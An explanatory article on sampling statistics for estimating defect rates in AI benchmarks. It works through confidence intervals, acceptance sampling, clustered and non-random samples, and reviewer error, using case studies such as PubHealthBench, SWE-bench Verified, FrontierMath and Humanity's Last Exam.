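In a simple random sample, the gap between the sample's defect rate and the whole batch's has variance (1 − f) × S²/n, where n is the number of items reviewed and f is the fraction of the batch reviewed. S² measures how much single items vary, and for defects it is almost exactly the batch's defect rate times one minus that rate. The correction factor, 1 − f, falls to zero when reviewers have read every item, because then there is nothing left to estimate.

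The gap on the right is larger than the gap on the left by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so its variance is larger by the square of that factor:

> variance of (sample rate − remainder rate) = (1 − f) × S²/n ÷ (1 − f)² = S²/n ÷ (1 − f)

The correction therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − f for the whole batch but divides it by 1 − f for the unreviewed items. The table shows the effect for a batch of 1,600 items with a 5% defect rate. The margins are in percentage points at 95% confidence and use the simple symmetric approximation to keep the comparison clear.

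| Items reviewed | No correction | Whole batch | Unread remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 | ±3.6 |
| 800 | ±1.5 | ±1.1 | ±2.1 |
| 1,440 | ±1.1 | ±0.4 | ±3.6 |

In the last row, reviewers have read 90% of the batch, yet their estimate of the remainder's defect rate is no better than when they had read 10%. This is because the remainder is also a random selection. When only 160 items are left, their defect rate can differ from the average as much as the rate in a sample of 160 can. The extra reading still reduces the uncertainty about how many defective items remain, from about 51 items (3.6 points of 1,440) to about 6 (3.6 points of 160).

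The difference is small when only a tenth of the batch has been reviewed. Allowing for it changes the range for the invented benchmark from 37–138 unread defects to about 36–142. But a builder who has read half the batch and applies the usual correction will report a margin for the unread items that is half as wide as it should be.

### Samples with no defects

When reviewers read 24 items and find nothing wrong, a true defect rate of up to about 12% is still reasonably compatible with that result. If the rate is p, each item is sound with probability 1 − p, and all 24 are sound with probability (1 − p)²⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 12%. In a benchmark where one item in eight or nine is defective, a reviewer who reads 24 will therefore find no defects about one time in twenty.

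| Items read, none defective | Highest rate still compatible (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a random sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items read gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. The bound is one-sided because a sample with no errors can't rule out any rate below it, including zero.

The first row applies to the small DROP trial by Gill and colleagues. The 16 valid questions in that trial were not evidence that the rate of invalid questions was below the 11% the researchers later found in the larger set.

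### What repair changes

After a review, builders usually fix or delete the defective items they found. In the invented benchmark, this leaves no defects among the 160 reviewed items. The other 1,440 are unchanged, so the best estimate of their defect rate is still 5%, with the same range of 37 to 138 defects.

The expected defect rate for all 2,000 items falls only a little, from 4.2% to 3.6% (with a range of about 1.8% to 6.9%). The builders expected 80 defects among the 1,600 machine-generated items and have removed 8, so about 72 remain, or 4.5% of the machine-generated items. They also repaired the 4 defects among the 400 human-written items.

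NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives a formula for the defect rate of a manufactured batch that passes inspection, after inspectors replace the defective items they find. If they inspect n of the N items, the new rate is the original rate times (N − n)/N, the share of items not inspected. In NIST's example, inspecting 52 items from a batch of 10,000 lowers the defect rate from 3% to 2.98%.

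If the defects that builders find share a cause, they can also fix items nobody has read. For example, if three of the eight defective items were missing a table, builders could check every question that mentions a table and might fix dozens of unread items. The 5% estimate would then be out of date, and they would need to review a new random sample from the revised set to replace it.

### PubHealthBench

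Harris and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency built PubHealthBench from UK government health guidance that the agency publishes. It is a good real-world example because they drew the reviewed sample at random and reported an interval.

They split 1,150 documents into 20,488 sections and had a language model pick out those that contained a public health recommendation. They also dropped very long sections, which left 7,946. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote two questions for each section, each with one correct option and six wrong ones. This produced 15,666 candidate questions in the right format.

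An older Llama model checked the candidates for errors and flagged about 8% of them, which left 14,440. Harris and colleagues then removed questions based on withdrawn guidance and balanced the questions from web pages and PDFs. The finished benchmark has 8,090 questions. They kept about 4,000 unused PDF questions in reserve.

People with data science or public health experience reviewed 800 of the 8,090 questions in two rounds. In the first round, pairs of reviewers independently judged 150 questions, and the whole group settled any disagreements, which also helped them see where they were applying the instructions differently. In the second round, the same reviewers judged the other 650 alone. They rated each question good, acceptable or invalid. An acceptable question could be missing some context or have silly wrong options, as long as the labelled answer was still the best one.

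Reviewers found 44 of the 800 sampled questions invalid, or 5.5%, with a Wilson interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,290 unreviewed questions would be invalid, with a range of roughly 300 to 530. In most of the invalid questions, an option marked wrong was as good as the labelled answer, which limits the damage to scores.

The estimate doesn't directly cover the 4,000 questions in reserve, because those all come from PDFs and the benchmark's questions come from a mixture of sources. It also can't show how much the automatic filter helped, because the reviewers saw only questions that had passed it.

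Harris and colleagues tested the filter on a different set of 150 questions, taken from the earliest version of the pipeline, which made many more mistakes. Two experts sorted these questions into five categories, such as "ambiguous question" and "multiple correct answers". Harris and colleagues estimated that the filter would have cut the error rate in that set from about 16% to 8%, but it flagged 44% of the questions, most of which were sound. They accepted this because new questions cost very little to generate.

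The two experts agreed on 81% of these early questions. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most of the questions were valid and two people who nearly always say "valid" will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.39. With 81% agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 69% of the questions, so the experts achieved 12 of the 31 percentage points possible beyond chance.

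The 81% and the 0.39 do not apply to the final review, which used a better set of questions, three ratings instead of five categories, and a round of discussion. But they show that even experts found it hard to decide whether a question was valid. The interval of 4.1% to 7.3% accounts only for the randomness of the sample, not for this difficulty, and 650 of the 800 judgements came from a single reader.

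### The rate for a group and the chance for one item

If 5.5% of the questions are invalid, a question picked at random from the unread ones has about a 94.5% chance of being valid. The chance for a particular question can be quite different once something is known about it.

PubHealthBench's results make it possible to see by how much. Harris and colleagues tested models on 760 of the reviewed questions and reported accuracy separately for valid and invalid ones. Their percentages for GPT-4.5 imply the following counts:

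| GPT-4.5's answer | Questions | Invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | 706 | 30 | 4% |
| Didn't match the label | 54 | 12 | 22% |

Among the reviewed questions, those where GPT-4.5's answer differed from the label were about five times as likely to be invalid as those where it matched. If the unreviewed questions follow the same pattern, the ones with mismatched answers are much more likely to be invalid than the overall rate suggests. Most of them would still be valid, though, and most of the invalid questions would be ones where GPT-4.5's answer matched the label. Someone therefore has to read a question to find out whether it is invalid.

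A benchmark's overall defect rate doesn't show whether a particular unreviewed item is defective, which matters when a conclusion depends on that item. For example, a developer might argue that their model's only failure on a safety test came from a bad item. A 5% defect rate for the benchmark doesn't settle that, so someone would need to read the item, which might take only a few minutes.

### Deciding whether to accept a batch

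Sometimes builders only need to decide whether a batch is good enough to release or needs more work, and don't need to know its defect rate. *Acceptance sampling* is designed for this decision. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Klie and colleagues propose it for labelled data.

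Before reading anything, the builders choose four numbers:

- the *acceptable rate*, a defect rate they would be happy to release;
- the *unacceptable rate*, a higher one they want to catch;
- the *producer's risk*, the probability of rejecting a batch that is at the acceptable rate;
- the *consumer's risk*, the probability of accepting a batch that is at the unacceptable rate.

Batches between the two rates can go either way, and the builders have to be comfortable with that.

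In a *single sampling plan*, reviewers read a fixed number of items and accept the batch if they find no more than a set number of defects. To find the smallest plan, they start by allowing no defects. They work out the largest sample that a good batch would pass often enough, and the smallest sample that a bad batch would pass rarely enough. If the second number is no bigger than the first, it is the sample size. Otherwise, they allow one more defect and try again.

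The table gives the smallest plans for several settings. The first two rows use the "strict" and "relaxed" settings from Klie and colleagues for a batch of 1,000, and the third applies the relaxed settings to a very large batch. The last row is a worked example for packaged goods from *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026).

| Batch size | Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk | Items to read | Defects allowed |
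|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 1% | 10% | 360 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 175 | 6 |
| Very large | 2% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 226 | 8 |
| Very large | 1% | 5% | 2% | 15% | 144 | 4 |

The invented benchmark, with 8 defects in 160 items, would fail the last plan. Distinguishing a 1% defect rate from 3% requires reviewing far more items than distinguishing 1% from 5%, and a plan that reviews too few items often passes batches with high defect rates. NIST calculates the odds for a plan that reviews 52 items and passes the batch if it has at most 3 defects among them. A batch with a 1% defect rate nearly always passes, but one with 5% passes 74% of the time and one with 10% passes 22% of the time.

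A consumer's risk of 20% means that one in five bad batches will pass. The share of passing batches that are bad also depends on how often the pipeline produces bad batches. If it produces only bad ones, every batch that passes is bad, however strict the plan.

A *sequential plan* reduces how many items reviewers read by letting them stop as soon as the evidence is clear. They read items one at a time in random order. After each item, they divide the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. They reject the batch if this ratio reaches an upper limit, accept it if the ratio reaches a lower limit, and otherwise read another item.

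Under the standard formulas, with the relaxed settings and a very large batch, reviewers can accept the batch after 51 items if all of them are sound. Each defect they find delays acceptance by about 30 items, and four defects within the first 32 items are enough to reject. On average, they read about 110 items if the true defect rate is 2% and about 117 if it is 5%, compared with 226 for the single plan. The average rises to around 150 for rates in between, because defects are too frequent for quick acceptance and too rare for quick rejection. A review could occasionally run much longer, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the single plan and using its limit to decide.

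These formulas use the binomial distribution. The standard on the method, BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, allows the binomial for a one-off batch if the batch is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10%. For smaller batches, the stopping rules need the hypergeometric distribution, and Klie and colleagues provide software for this.

Acceptance sampling can reportedly cut the number of items to read by up to half while giving "the same statistical guarantees". The saving is real, but it comes from comparing the best sequential plan with a sample large enough for a narrow confidence interval. Builders can use the interval to estimate roughly how many defects to expect among the unread items, whereas a pass shows only that the batch passed a test most bad batches would fail.

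Dividing the defects by the items read when a sequential plan stops also gives a biased estimate of the defect rate. Rejection tends to come just after a run of defects, so the estimate is too high in batches that fail, and it tends to be too low in batches that pass quickly. If a batch is rejected because four of its first 20 items are defective, the decision is right, but 20% probably overstates the batch's defect rate. Builders who intend to publish a rate can avoid this bias by fixing the sample size in advance and reading the whole sample.

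## When the reviewed items do not represent the rest

In the invented benchmark, reviewers read 160 of the 1,600 machine-generated items and found 8 defective. The other 1,440 could all be sound or all be defective, so the readings alone show only that the 1,600 contain between 8 and 1,448 defects. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for any partly checked set and keeps them separate from confidence intervals, which depend on how reviewers chose the items. Only the random draw justified the much narrower range of 37 to 138 defects among the unread items.

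A random draw works because every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If that chance is the same for every item, the sample's defect rate is a fair estimate for the rest. If the chances differ, the builders can correct for that with weights. Choosing items that look typical doesn't give every item a known, nonzero chance.

### Pooled sources

Pooling the reviewed items in the invented benchmark gives 12 defects in 560 items, or 2.1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.2% to 3.7%. That interval excludes both the 5% estimate for the machine-generated items and the 4.2% estimate for the whole benchmark, which weights each source by its share of the items (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%). Pooling narrowed the interval by enlarging the sample, but it also biased the estimate of the benchmark's defect rate.

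The same mistake can happen when several models generate the items. Suppose one model wrote 1,400 of the 1,600 items and another wrote the other 200. Reviewers read 80 from each and find 7 defects in the first group and 1 in the second. The pooled rate is 5%, but weighting by the number of items each model wrote gives 7.8%.

In *BenchBench* (2026), two raters checked 25 items from each of the six models that generated them, and at least one rater found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 items that both had fully rated. This 3.4% rate applies to the whole generated set only if the six models wrote similar numbers of items or produced flawed ones equally often, and 25 items per model are too few to check the second condition. Reporting results separately for each source avoids this problem, as in *Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (2026), where annotators checked 100 entries based on Wikipedia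 and 50 based on the news site TechCrunch.

### Related items

Suppose the generator produced the 1,600 items by filling in each of 80 templates 20 times with different names and numbers. Reviewing all 160 items from 8 templates is convenient, since a reviewer has to understand only eight problems. If the reviewers draw the 8 templates at random, every item still has a one-in-ten chance of selection, and the estimate is right on average. But it is much less precise than an estimate from 160 items drawn individually, because one mistake in a template can spoil all 20 of its items.

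The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the items from one template are. It is 0 if two items from the same template are no more likely to share a defect than two from different templates, and 1 if every template is either entirely sound or entirely defective.

The loss of precision follows from adding up variances. Call the variance of a single item σ². The number of defects in 20 unrelated items has variance 20σ². If the items are related, each of the 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs adds another ρσ². With ρ = 0.3, the total is 20σ² + 114σ² = 134σ², or 6.7 times as much. For m items per template, this ratio is

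> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the 160 items by 6.7 gives about 24, so reviewing them is roughly as informative as reviewing 24 independent items. If the reviewers found 8 defects among the 160, the interval would run from about 1% to 21% instead of 2.6% to 9.6%. The wider interval is still approximate, because eight templates give little information about how much templates differ.

| Correlation within templates (ρ) | Design effect | Independent items that 160 are worth |
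|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160 |
| 0.037 | 1.7 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 0.74 | 15.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 |

The values 0.037 and 0.74 come from real benchmarks, although they describe models' scores rather than defects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates, and 0.037 for programming tasks taken from the same code repository. With 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as unrelated, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

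Other generated sets vary in how much independent information their questions carry. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 6,690 questions in *DiagnosticIQ* from 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment. They estimate that these questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule. The 35,368 variants of 100 maths problems in *ASyMOB* (2025) carry about as much information as 1,440 independent questions, after allowing for differences in difficulty.

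Defects can cluster more or less strongly than scores do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong labels to errors in older datasets that later benchmarks had copied, sometimes into many generated variants. ρ is close to 1 if most defects arise that way, and close to 0 if they are occasional generator errors in individual items. The 0.3 in the example is an assumption, and builders would have to estimate the real value from their own review.

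Spreading the same 160 readings over all 80 templates, two from each, largely avoids the problem. With ρ = 0.3, the variance is then about 30% lower than for 160 items drawn at random from the whole set, since no template is left out. However, reviewers have to understand 80 problems instead of eight. Qiu saw a similar but small gain with programming tasks, where taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly more stable scores than taking 40 tasks at random. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks.

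### Items that models fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A model has to fix each bug and pass tests it can't see. People wrote the tasks and the tests, and three engineers screened each task before release.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function by a name that does not appear in the task, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that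 were not specified in the task, and the remaining 7 had other problems.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the audited tasks, not to the whole benchmark, because flawed tasks were more likely to be selected. When a test rejects correct fixes, o3 fails the task, so the task looks hard and goes to the auditors. The other 362 tasks had no chance of selection.

The audit still shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. If the other 362 were all flawed too, the rate would be 89%. That is very unlikely, since o3 solved them consistently, but a flawed task can still be solved. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorized some of the original fixes, and a model that has memorized a fix can pass a test that an equally good solution would fail.

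Nine months later, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge all 500 tasks. Both models considered the tests too strict in 117 tasks, or 23%. The rate depended heavily on difficulty:

| Tasks | Share with tests judged too strict |
|---|---|
| Solved by none of the 30 best systems | 85% |
| Solved by at least 90% of them | 5% |
| All 500 | 23% |

In a separate check, the judges wrongly flagged only 4% of tasks known to be fine. An audit of the hardest tasks should therefore find a much higher rate of flawed tasks than in the benchmark as a whole.

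Choosing tasks that a model fails also hides tests that are so weak they accept wrong fixes. These tests make a task look easy, so it never reaches the auditors. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier study of the 30 best systems, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed the original tests. The 16.4% floor leaves out nearly all defects of this type.

The benchmark in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) has ten questions for each fact. If four leading models all failed at least one of a fact's questions, a person read all ten. This applied to 237 facts, and 43 were bad enough to remove. Reviewers then checked 50 facts where three of the four models had answered incorrectly and found three errors. The paper concludes that low-quality questions are uncommon in the remaining data, including the items that nobody read.

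That may well be true, since the rate fell from 18% to 6% as the models did better. But it depends on the rate continuing to fall for questions that most models answer "correctly". When a wrong label matches a common misconception, the models may agree with it, and this procedure would miss the error. A random sample of the remaining facts would have tested this assumption.

### Items that a model is unsure about

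Some builders have a model score its confidence in each label, then review the labels with low scores. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) did this for a test of software that extracts information, such as who may take part, from clinical trial plans. For each piece of information, GPT-5 compared one human answer with two from other models, then produced a final label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

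Two experts divided the 40 labels with the lowest scores between them and confirmed 35. Both also checked 24 labels drawn at random from the rest and confirmed them all. They rejected 5 of 64 labels, or 7.8%, but that percentage isn't useful because it depends on how many labels of each kind they chose to read.

The study covers 40 types of information in 23 trial plans, or roughly 920 labels. The 40 doubtful labels represent only themselves, since the experts were certain to read them. The 24 random ones represent the other 880, so each stands for about 37. *Inverse-probability weighting* applies the same reasoning to any sample with known chances of selection:

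> estimated number of defects = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the defective items found

An item with a one-in-37 chance of selection counts as 37 items when it is selected, so on average it counts once. The method also works if the chances change during the review, as long as the reviewers record them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses such weights when a procedure decides step by step which texts people should annotate.

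For the clinical trial labels, the estimate is 5 × 1 + 0 × 37 = 5 wrong labels out of 920, or 0.5%. If the experts had rejected one of the 24 random labels, the estimate would have been about 42, or 4.5%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that small chances of selection produce large weights and unstable estimates like this one.

Even with no errors in 24 random labels, the error rate could be as high as about 12%, which would mean more than 100 wrong labels among the 880. The 40 doubtful labels do not narrow that range. Babaeipour and colleagues may be right that their labels are about as accurate as those from fully manual double-blind annotation, but 24 labels are too few to support that estimate.

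Choi and colleagues recommend using confidence scores to group the items into bands, drawing randomly within each band, and weighting each band's result by its size. The method works even if the scores are inaccurate, because they only determine which band an item belongs to. Their simulations estimated how often GPT-5.5 answered MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The true figure was 80.5%, and estimates from samples of 200 answers were right on average.

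Dividing the 200 readings equally among the bands gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because some bands were tiny and their readings would have been more useful in the large ones. Dividing them in proportion to each band's size reduced the error to 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 200, without bands, would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, which is only slightly worse than the proportional split and much better than the equal one.

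### Items with no chance of selection

Weighting can't correct for items that reviewers could never have selected, because an item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, which here is zero. In Qiu's example, a sample consists of 40 programming tasks from a single repository, and only three of the twelve repositories have that many tasks. No weighting can then give an unbiased score for the whole benchmark, because tasks from the other nine could never appear in the sample.

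The same problem affects *AICompanionBench*, a test of whether models can recognize unsafe conversations between people and the companion chatbot Replika. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, started with 43,851 conversations that users had posted on Reddit and narrowed them down in several steps:

1. Three models screened all the conversations, and at least two of the three called 8,666 of them unsafe.
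2. Three more models judged those 8,666.
3. Ren and colleagues selected the 1,595 conversations that four of the six models had called unsafe, and added a sample of 700 that five or six had.
4. One of the researchers read these 2,295 and kept 2,123.

The 35,185 conversations that dropped out at the first step had no chance of review. Any unsafe ones among them are missing from the benchmark, and the conversations that remain can't show how many there were.

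About 48% of the finished benchmark is sexual behaviour, while categories such as manipulation are rare. Ren and colleagues say that this imbalance reflects how common the different problems are in real conversations, but it also reflects which problems the screening models detected. Manipulation was the category that the tested models identified least reliably, so screening may well have removed more of it than of openly sexual content. The sample also includes every conversation with four "unsafe" verdicts but only some of those with five or six. Weights could correct for this uneven sampling if the total number of conversations with five or six verdicts were known, but they could not correct for what the screening missed.

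The selection also affects the benchmark's 465 harmless conversations, because at least four models had labelled each one unsafe during screening. Mistral Medium 3 labelled 417 of them harmful, a false positive rate of 90%. Its rate on ordinary harmless conversations could be far lower, because the selected ones are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

Reading 300 random conversations from the 35,185 would have helped estimate how many unsafe ones the screening missed. If all 300 were harmless, the screening probably missed no more than about 350. The sampling method in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) includes a similar protection. It concentrates on the labels that matter most to a score but gives every group of items a minimum chance of selection.

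Many review procedures lack that protection. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), two models score each item on ten criteria, and people read an item only if either model gives it less than 7 or the two disagree substantially. Nobody reads the items that both models approve, but such items can still be defective, as the human readers of KLEAR found.

### Samples from an earlier version, or picked by hand

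A random sample can also come from the wrong set. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on company records, three annotators checked 100 question-answer pairs, 50 that an automated filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. Twenty-nine of the pairs were rejected by at least one annotator, and the filter had also rejected all 29.

The 29% figure comes from a half-and-half mix of accepted and rejected items that exists only in this check. Rejected items don't enter the benchmark unless someone revises them, so the relevant result is that annotators rejected none of the 50 items the filter accepted. If those 50 were a random selection, the defect rate among accepted items is probably below about 6%. The check doesn't cover revised items.

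Sampling before the final filter usually makes a benchmark look worse than it is, because the filter then removes some of the defects, as it did in PADMÉ. Sampling before the final edits can make it look better than it is, because edits such as CSEBenchmark's replacement options can add defects that aren't in the sample. Sampling from the finished version avoids both problems.

Hand-picked samples are harder to correct because nobody knows what chance the other items had of being picked. Babaeipour and colleagues created 35 pairs of answers with human scores to check the model that graded their extraction software. They also used these pairs to refine the grading instructions. With the final instructions, the model reproduced the human scores with an average error below 0.07 on a five-point scale, but this mostly shows that the instructions fit the 35 pairs used to refine them.

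Jia and colleagues chose their 160 scenarios by position in a filtered list. That is harmless if position is unrelated to quality, but a random draw would not have required that assumption. If experts pick whatever looks interesting or is quick to check, there may be no selection rule to examine. *Don't Match the Noise* lists how to estimate each item's chance of selection in such cases as an open problem. Builders can still repair the defects that experts find this way, but they can't apply the defect rate among the reviewed items to the rest.

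## Errors that human reviewers miss

In the invented benchmark, reviewers marked 8 of 160 randomly chosen items as defective. Because the draw was random, 5% is a fair estimate of the share of unread items that the same reviewers would have marked, but it is a fair estimate of the share that are defective only if the reviewers judge every item correctly. To do that, they may have to solve a hard problem, recognize that an option listed as wrong is also right, or notice that a question depends on an unstated assumption.

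### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

*Reviewer sensitivity* is the probability that a reviewer marks a defective item as defective. *Reviewer specificity* is the probability that a reviewer passes a sound item. The *apparent defect rate* is the share of reviewed items that reviewers mark as defective.

The model that judged BenchMaker's questions caught three of the six defective ones (50% sensitivity) and passed 72 of the 74 sound ones (97% specificity).

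Suppose the reviewers of the invented benchmark have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. If 10 of the 160 items are defective, they will catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 3 of the 150 sound ones. The total is about 8 flagged items, as in the example, which would suggest a defect rate of 5% when the true rate is 6.25%.

In general:

> apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

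The first term is the defects that reviewers catch, and the second is their false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

> true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An apparent rate of 5% can therefore correspond to quite different true rates:

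| Sensitivity | Specificity | True defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 98% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 96% | 2.2% |

Most items are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, and small changes in specificity matter. At a specificity of 95%, reviewers would flag 5% of the items in a benchmark with no defects. If they flag less than 5%, the formula gives a negative defect rate, which means that the assumed specificity is too low or that the sample happened to produce few false alarms.

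Reading more items doesn't correct for the defects that reviewers miss. Suppose sensitivity is 50% and specificity is perfect. With 160 items read, the 95% interval for the apparent defect rate is 2.6% to 9.6%, and correcting both ends gives 5.1% to 19%. If the same reviewers read all 1,600 machine-generated items, there would be no sampling uncertainty, but they would report 80 defects (5%) when the true number was 160. The benchmark would still contain 80 defective items after the builders repaired the reported ones, even though the builders could truthfully say that people had checked every item.

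The correction requires a separate measurement of sensitivity, and any uncertainty in that measurement carries over to the corrected rate. If the builders know only that sensitivity is between 40% and 80%, and specificity is perfect, an apparent rate of 5% means a true rate between 6.25% and 12.5%. Reviewing more items does not narrow that range. The builders can measure sensitivity by mixing items with known defects into the review and counting how many the reviewers catch. But planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the test overstates sensitivity.

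### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. It shows how many errors expert review can miss. Mathematicians wrote the problems, so it provides no evidence about how often models write defective items.

Expert mathematicians peer-reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors that needed correcting in about 1 in 20 problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Epoch AI later reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*).

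Both figures turned out to be far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that most of the flags were probably valid, and that a thorough human review would follow. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released a month later, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

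The gap between 1 in 20 and 42% could come from chance, from a narrower definition of an error in 2024, or from errors that the second reviewers missed. According to *FrontierMath*, an encyclopedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru, the reviewers of the 2024 sample read 35 problems and found two with wrong answers, six with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Two in 35 is close to 1 in 20, so the published rate seems to count only the wrong answers.

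Chance alone can't explain the gap. If 42% of the problems had contained errors that the second reviewers would have caught and counted, a random sample of 35 would include two or fewer such problems about twice in a million draws. Even at a rate of one third, this would happen about once in 9,000 draws.

The definition makes a large difference. The table assumes that no problem had more than one of the three faults:

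| What counts as an error | Problems, out of 35 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 | 6% | 1.6% to 19% |
| Wrong answers and missing assumptions | 8 | 23% | 12% to 39% |
| All three faults | 10 | 29% | 16% to 45% |

A missing assumption can be as damaging as a wrong answer, because a solver who assumes something else may reach a different result. Counting both kinds of error gives a rate of 23%. If a third of all problems were faulty, a sample of 35 would show a rate of 23% or lower about one time in eight. On the broadest count, the interval includes even 42%. The 42% covers every problem that Epoch AI changed or removed, so it may include errors that never lowered a model's score. Much of the gap between the reviews could therefore come from what each one counted as an error.

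The original peer reviewers clearly missed a lot, because the problems had already passed their review. It is harder to tell how much the second reviewers missed. Their broadest count is 13 points below the audit's figure, which could reflect missed errors, chance, or a difference between the early problems and those added later. The best way to find out would be to compare the 2024 and 2026 verdicts on the same 35 problems. The share of errors that the audit caught is also unknown, so the 203 unchanged problems may contain errors that neither the AI nor the human reviewers found.

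The errors probably distorted estimates of what models could do. Epoch AI judged that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of then-current models. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely too hard. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could account for the whole 30%. By July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were scoring 83% to 89% on the corrected version. These models are newer, so the higher scores reflect both improved models and the corrections to the problems.

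An earlier, smaller correction to Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, shows the effect on rankings most clearly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty problems found in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and five OpenAI models had in fact solved it. The other had a faulty problem statement, and when Epoch AI re-ran the stronger models on a corrected version, two of those five solved it. On a set of about 50 problems, two problems account for four percentage points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

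Models can also help find errors that people have missed through years of use. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong label, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases. At least 1.2% of the labels were therefore wrong, and the true share could be higher because the comparison misses any wrong label that the models agree with.

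### Humanity's Last Exam

Error rates for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects, varied even more under different reviewing rules. Its makers had people write the questions and kept only those that leading models failed. Expert reviewers then checked them, but didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared a benchmark's chemistry and biology answers with published research and reported that the literature contradicted about 30% of them. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check on similar subjects and found that experts disagreed with the answer 18% of the time. The two checks can give different results for the same question, because an expert may accept an answer without knowing of a paper that contradicts it, or may know the paper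 and consider it mistaken.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged, which required that reviewers find no error in the question or answer and no serious ambiguity. For questions that looked fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and internal experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained "uncertain".

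The 73% figure is not necessarily the share of questions that were defective. An "uncertain" label often reflects the limits of the auditors' expertise, because they attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Many repairs also seem to have changed only the worked solution, which scorers don't use.

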